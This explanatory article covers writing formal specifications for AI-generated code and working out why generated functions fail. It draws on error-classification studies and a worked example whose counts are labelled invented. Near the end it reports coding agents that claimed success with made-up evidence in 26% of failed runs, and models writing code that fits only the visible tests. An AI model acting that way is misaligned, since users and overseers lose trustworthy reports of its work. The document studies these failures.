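A proof may cost only about a dollar, but a good specification is expensive to write. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts took several person-weeks to write Rocq specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of six models from 2025 or earlier, produced specifications that passed the researchers' checks for 28.05% of the problems. This figure is a poor measure of the specifications' quality, because a model also had to prove that its specification accepted each test case, and even the experts' specifications passed that step only 30.49% of the time.

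A proof is most worth the effort when the requirement is much simpler than the code and even a rare failure would do serious harm. For example, a sorting function must return the same items as its input, in sorted order, however complicated its algorithm is. Lahiri mentions parsers (programs that read structured data), login checks and financial transactions, where a single gap can do great harm. For `longest`, the postcondition is about as long as the code, and the earlier check on thousands of random lists gives nearly as much confidence for less work. A proof can't help with a request as vague as "make a fair schedule", and the three clauses for `longest` don't cover the ban on built-in sorting.

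### Users who can't read logic

Someone who can't judge the code probably can't judge a formal specification either. If a model writes the specification and the user approves it without understanding it, the proof shows only that the model's code matches the model's own specification.

In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students gave generated specifications about the same ratings as the reference versions for how well they explained what C functions do. This suggests that specifications may be easier to read than people expect. But all the students had training in the specification language, and finding a specification clear doesn't show that a reader would spot a missing clause.

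Asking the user questions works only if the questions use terms the user understands. In a dialogue from *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), an agent asks a simulated developer how many "conjuncts" (clauses joined by "and") the postcondition should have. Most people who need a function written couldn't answer that.

A better reply is to show the user examples instead of the logic. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) recommends working with people who know the subject to agree on cases that the specification must accept or reject, and rerunning those cases whenever the specification changes. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for disagreements between candidate programs, as ClarifyGPT does, but asks the user only whether a proposed result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about generated code rose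 from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and TiCoder chose between programs rather than checking formal specifications.

A tool can apply the same idea to specifications by searching for an input on which the specification accepts two different results. For `longest` without the tie clause, it would find that `['b', 'a']` may give either `'b'` or `'a'`, and the user could pick one without reading any logic. If no such input exists, the specification allows at most one result for each input, but that result could still be wrong, so the user should also check some ordinary examples.

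## Finding out why a particular function came out wrong

When a function fails a test or a proof, the fault may be in the code, the specification or the check itself. Most people start by reading the code. Researchers have sorted thousands of failed functions by kind of error, which helps readers know what to look for, but finding out why a particular function failed usually takes an experiment.

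### What failed functions look like

The most detailed classifications of errors in single functions cover older models. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval problems from six models released in 2022 and 2023. They debugged each solution by hand, following the model's own approach instead of the reference solution, and labelled where the error was and what the mistake was.

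When the errors were classified by location, more than 40% were whole blocks of code that were wrong or missing. The most common errors by meaning were an approach that could not solve the problem and an incorrect condition. About 82% of the solutions with a faulty `if` statement still passed some of their tests, so a partial pass may indicate a faulty condition. Some errors were as small as checking for a letter instead of a word. One problem asks how many sentences start with the word "I", and GPT-4's code checked only for the letter, so it would have counted "It is raining".

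For all six models, the failed tasks had longer descriptions and longer correct solutions than the solved ones. When the description was longer than 150 words, 64.0% of the failures were what Wang and colleagues call garbage code, meaning comments with no code, irrelevant code or a hopeless approach.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, looked only at code that ran and returned wrong results. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote Python and Java functions for HumanEval problems and for CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real projects. These are the totals:

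| Mistake | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code unrelated to a workable approach | 115 | 38% |
| Missing or wrong condition | 105 | 34% |
| Slightly wrong output format | 39 | 13% |
| Wrong formula or logic | 16 | 5% |
| Misused library function | 16 | 5% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 7 | 2% |
| Wrong position in a list | 7 | 2% |

All but seven of the formatting mistakes came from CoderEval, where a function has to fit in with other code.

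The mix also changes with difficulty. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, sorted 5,072 failures by seven models of the time. The table shows GPT-4's results on three benchmarks and on 140 functions from GitHub projects started in 2024:

| Tasks | Passed | Syntax error | Failed while running | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 13.4% |
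| MBPP+ | 79.2% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| APPS+ (competition problems) | 51.5% | 1.2% | 7.2% | 39.3% |
| GitHub functions | 44.3% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 37.1% |

On HumanEval+, 54.4% of the seven models' misunderstandings and logic errors were failures to handle edge cases. On APPS+, 69.1% of such errors fell into a catch-all category that includes misreading the whole problem.

Newer models make similar kinds of mistake on larger tasks. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) tests five models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whole classes, which are groups of functions that share data. Three annotators examined 500 failures and attributed 56.2% to faulty logic, 38.0% to broken links between functions, data or libraries, and 0.6% to syntax. The researchers chose classes in which at least one function worked, which partly explains why syntax errors were rare.

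*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) draws on repository histories, conversations with AI systems and interviews with developers, and counts 71 cases of an incorrect algorithm, 44 of missing edge cases, 36 of the wrong library function and 32 of the right function with the wrong parameters. *FrontierOR* (2026), which covers programs for large optimization problems, shows that strong models can make different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.6 most often misstated or left out a constraint (39.1% of its errors), while Claude Fable 5 most often made implementation errors (32.0%).

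### Why the type of error does not give the cause

Suppose that `longest` crashes on an empty list. Anyone classifying the code would call this a missing edge case, but at least three causes are possible:

- The docstring doesn't mention empty lists.
- The docstring says to return `None`, and the model overlooked it.
- The docstring rules out empty lists, and the test should not have used one.

The faulty code could be identical in all three cases. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Unreliable in Practice?* when they classified 86,726 compilation and runtime errors. They left out programs that ran without error but returned wrong results, because classifying those requires judging what the program was meant to do.

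Causes are harder to label than symptoms, even when the labeller can read the whole conversation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected a coding agent. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the symptom 79% of the time and on the cause 65% of the time. In episodes where the agent had misread what the developer wanted, 44.1% of the requests had left out something important. The other misreadings must have had a different cause.

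An error message can be just as misleading. The most common error in Claude Opus 4.5's failures on *FeatureBench* (2026) was Python's `NameError`, which means the code used an undefined name. Many of the other crashes happened because the model guessed how a component in another file worked instead of opening the file.

Chen, Li and colleagues guessed which part of the prompt had misled the model, changed that part and ran the tests on the new code. If the code passed, they counted their guess as confirmed. In one problem, the function had to check whether two words "have the same characters", but the model's code also compared how often each character occurred. When the researchers changed the phrase to "the same set of unique characters", the new code passed.

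Misleading wording accounted for 143 of the 292 reported causes (49%). Poor or missing examples accounted for 48 and overlooked edge cases for 43. The rest were misleading function names (20), incorrect assumptions about the programming language (20) and requirements placed where the model missed them (18).

A single pass after one edit could be luck, as with the shortened prompts in the study by Akli and colleagues. Repeated attempts before and after each change make this method more reliable.

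### Seven checks on `longest`

Suppose the docstring of `longest` no longer includes the tie rule or the example `['a', 'b', 'c']`. The function belongs in the file described earlier, where `shortest` returns the last of several tied strings and an old comment reads "Ties go to the last string." The user wants `longest` to return the first. The model's code returns `'aa'` for `['x', 'bb', 'cc', 'aa']`, but the test requires `'bb'`.

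The user works through seven checks with 20 functions per condition. **The counts below are invented** to illustrate the reasoning.

| Check | Condition | Passes out of 20 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample again | Original prompt | 6 |
| 2. Check the test | The same 20 functions, graded without the tie test | 19 |
| 3. Restate the requirements | Original prompt, but the model lists the requirements first | 9 |
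| 4. Supply the missing detail | Tie rule and an example added | 14 |
| 5. Remove surrounding code | As in check 4, without `shortest` and the comment | 20 |
| 6. Split the task | Original prompt, in two parts | 7 |
| 7. Try a stronger model | Original prompt | 18 |

**Sampling again** shows whether the first failure was a fluke. Here the model can write the function the user wants but usually doesn't. If 19 samples had passed, the user could have kept one of them. On *ClassEval-Pro*, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 44.7% of the tasks with one attempt and 62.7% with the best of five. Even 20 failures in a row don't show that the model can't write the function, since a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Repeated failures also don't show whether the task is hard, the specification is missing a rule, or a test is wrong.

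**Checking the test against the specification** needs no new code. The shortened docstring allows `'bb'`, `'cc'` or `'aa'`, so the test requires something that the specification leaves open. Without that test, 19 of the same 20 functions pass, so 13 of the 14 failures were only about ties. Only the user can decide whether the test or the code is right, and this user keeps the test and corrects the docstring. If a model does the grading, its verdicts need checking too. *ReqEvolve* (2026) examined 31 failures and found that six were working code that a model judge had marked as broken.

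**Asking the model to restate the requirements** is useful mainly because the resulting list can show whether it misunderstood them. If the list includes a wrong requirement, such as "return the last of several tied strings", the user has found the misunderstanding. If the list is right but the code doesn't follow it, as sometimes happened in SWE-Clar, the problem is in the coding. A large rise in passes after the restatement would suggest that the model had overlooked something already in the prompt, although the extra reasoning could also have helped in other ways.

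The rise from 6 to 9 supports neither explanation, because a gap at least this large would appear about half the time even if restating the requirements had no effect.

Asking the model why it failed is less useful. Chen, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the faulty code, a correct version and the test failures, and asked for the cause. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.35. Giving it definitions of the six causes and tools for looking things up raised the score to 0.58.

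**Supplying the missing detail** raises the count from 6 to 14. Two equally good prompts would differ this much only about 3% of the time, so the missing rule probably explains many of the failures. But the new text might also have worked as a reminder to be careful. The user can test this by adding a sentence that contains no new rule. In one experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues, adding "You must consider all possible cases" made GPT-4 handle missing arrays. When a reminder like this works, the model could already produce a suitable answer without the rule but had left the case out. The prompt was probably missing information if only the rule works.

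**Removing the surrounding code** raises the count from 14 to 20, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. This suggests the same influence as in the buggy-prompt experiments. It doesn't show whether the helper or the comment was responsible, which the user can test by removing them separately.

A misleading function name can have the same effect. Chen, Li and colleagues describe a function, `remove_duplicates`, that had to delete every element occurring more than once. The model's code kept one copy of each. The model succeeded when they renamed the function `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce`, but the new name also states the requirement, so the edit combined two of the checks.

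The user can't deliver the file without its other functions, so the remedy is to put them back, state in the request that the docstring takes priority, and generate another 20 functions. The new batch also guards against false alarms, because with five independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, at least one would look significant about 23% of the time even if none of the changes mattered.

**Splitting the task** makes no real difference to `longest`, which was never too hard. If a model writes every part correctly but fails on the whole, the hard part is combining them. If splitting doesn't help, the task may still be too hard, because splitting creates new ways to fail. On *ClassEval-Pro*, writing the functions in dependency order, starting with those that rely on no others, raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 27.9% to 37.3% but lowered Kimi-K2's from 45.1% to 31.5%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro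 wrote each function without seeing the others, its rate fell from 44.7% to 1.3%.

Another way to split a task is to ask for the method in words before asking for code. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) does this with competition problems. For most models, incorrect plans usually had the wrong algorithm, which debugging the code would not fix.

A stronger model passes 18 times with the original prompt, even though the docstring still doesn't say which string to return when several tie for longest. The model may have written the familiar `max(strings, key=len)`, or remembered `longest` from HumanEval. The same 18 functions would have been wrong if the user had wanted the last tied string, so these passes don't show that the first model was too weak.

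When every model fails a task, the cause may be a tendency they share rather than a bad test or an especially hard problem. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes 12 repair tasks that no agent solved, although human annotators had rated them easy and each needed only a small change to one file. In ten of them, the agents found the right file but treated the symptom in the wrong part of the program.

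### Assigning failures to requirements, planning or coding

For larger tasks, some benchmarks try to record where each attempt first went wrong. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java projects in *SWE-RPG*. They used each project's discussions and the developers' accepted change to write two references per task. One lists requirements that the original request left implicit, 4.5 on average, and the other sets out a plan. In one task, a program wrongly strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files, and the request doesn't mention that the way it imports comma-separated files must not change.

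The researchers ran three agent programs with six models each, twice per task. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each failed run with the references and assigned it to the earliest stage that went wrong. Its labels matched the researchers' in 46 of 50 sampled runs.

The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and 46.7% of all runs failed at requirements or planning. The shares varied widely across the 18 combinations of agent program and model:

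| Stage | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Coding | 7.4% to 37.4% |

These figures describe well where runs first went wrong. They don't show how many runs would have succeeded if given the missing requirement, because a run that missed a requirement might also have had a later coding error. SWE-Clar is better evidence on that, since it gave agents the complete requirements and measured the change.

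Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of points in the references that an agent dealt with at any stage of its work. All three agent programs were best at the main purpose and scope of a change. Claude Code did worst on code structure and naming, where it covered 54.2% of the points. Codex (here OpenAI's coding agent, not the 2021 model) covered 42.0% of those points and 41.9% of the details about data structures. Coverage of the plans fell steadily from where to make a change to how to check it:

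| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to make the change | 79.7% | 65.6% | 43.8% |
| How to make it | 64.5% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| Constraints and checks | 41.6% | 37.1% | 24.8% |
| Tasks solved | 32.8% | 28.5% | 33.0% |

OpenCode had by far the lowest plan coverage but solved slightly more tasks than the others, so coverage predicts success poorly across these programs. Coverage may partly measure how much of its thinking an agent writes down, and an agent that writes less could also be easier to misdiagnose.

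Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, sorted failures by the kind of mistake instead of the stage. They examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025 on command-line tasks, and two people checked every label. In 57.9% of the runs, the agent had misused available information. In the largest group, 30.7% of all failures, it acted on an assumption it hadn't checked, and in another 14.9% it ignored or forgot a stated requirement. Lack of knowledge or ability accounted for 32.8% of failures, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest.

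The decisive mistake typically came at step 7 of a 27-step run, while the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one case, a command to enter the project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Someone diagnosing such a run should therefore read back from the error message to the last assumption the agent checked.

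### When test feedback repairs a function

Models can often fix their own code after a failed test, but the kind of feedback matters. Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of bug types and 120 of its own incorrect programs, with the result of running each program, and asked it to find and fix the faults. It repaired 29 programs in the first round and 6 of the remaining 91 in the second. Some of these might have passed on a fresh attempt without feedback.

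All the syntax errors disappeared in the first round. Of the programs that had failed while running, 23% then passed, but 46% ran to the end and returned a wrong result, so an agent can remove the error message and leave a fault that is harder to notice. Of the programs that already ran but returned wrong results, 23% passed after the first round and only 3% after the second. The feedback for these programs said only that the code's functionality was incorrect and included no failing input.

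A correct diagnosis helps a model repair its code. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 repair its own failed programs with and without the team's labels for the location and meaning of each error. On hard BigCodeBench problems, it fixed 12 of 84 programs with the labels and 3 without. On HumanEval, it fixed 7 of 18 with the labels and 4 without, a gap that could easily be chance. People who had already debugged the code wrote the labels, so a user would have to debug the code first.

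Wrong diagnoses waste a lot of effort. In the runs studied by Zhao and colleagues, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. Once a run could no longer be recovered, 24% of the agents kept repairing the wrong problem, and those runs accounted for 39% of wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence. If several repairs have failed, it makes sense to reconsider the diagnosis, preferably in a new conversation that doesn't contain the earlier theory.

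Feedback can also lead a model to write code that fits only the visible tests. Even without feedback, models sometimes write code that fits only the examples in the prompt. One HumanEval function should report whether a number is the product of three primes, as 30 is (2 × 3 × 5). InCoder, a small model from 2022, returned true for any number below 100 that is divisible by 3. This gives the right answer for 5, 10 and 30 but the wrong one for 6.

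A repair can go wrong in the same way without any intention to cheat. Suppose the model sees only the three examples in the full docstring of `longest`, and its code fails because it returns `'c'` for `['a', 'b', 'c']`. It might replace the last line with these two:

```python
most = max(len(s) for s in strings)
return min(s for s in strings if len(s) == most)
```

The new code returns the alphabetically first of the longest strings. It passes all three visible examples but returns `'aa'` for `['x', 'bb', 'cc', 'aa']`, so it still fails the hidden test. The feedback "expected `'a'`, got `'c'`" fits both the intended rule and the alphabetical one. Repeating the docstring's rule alongside the failed example would tell the model which one to follow.
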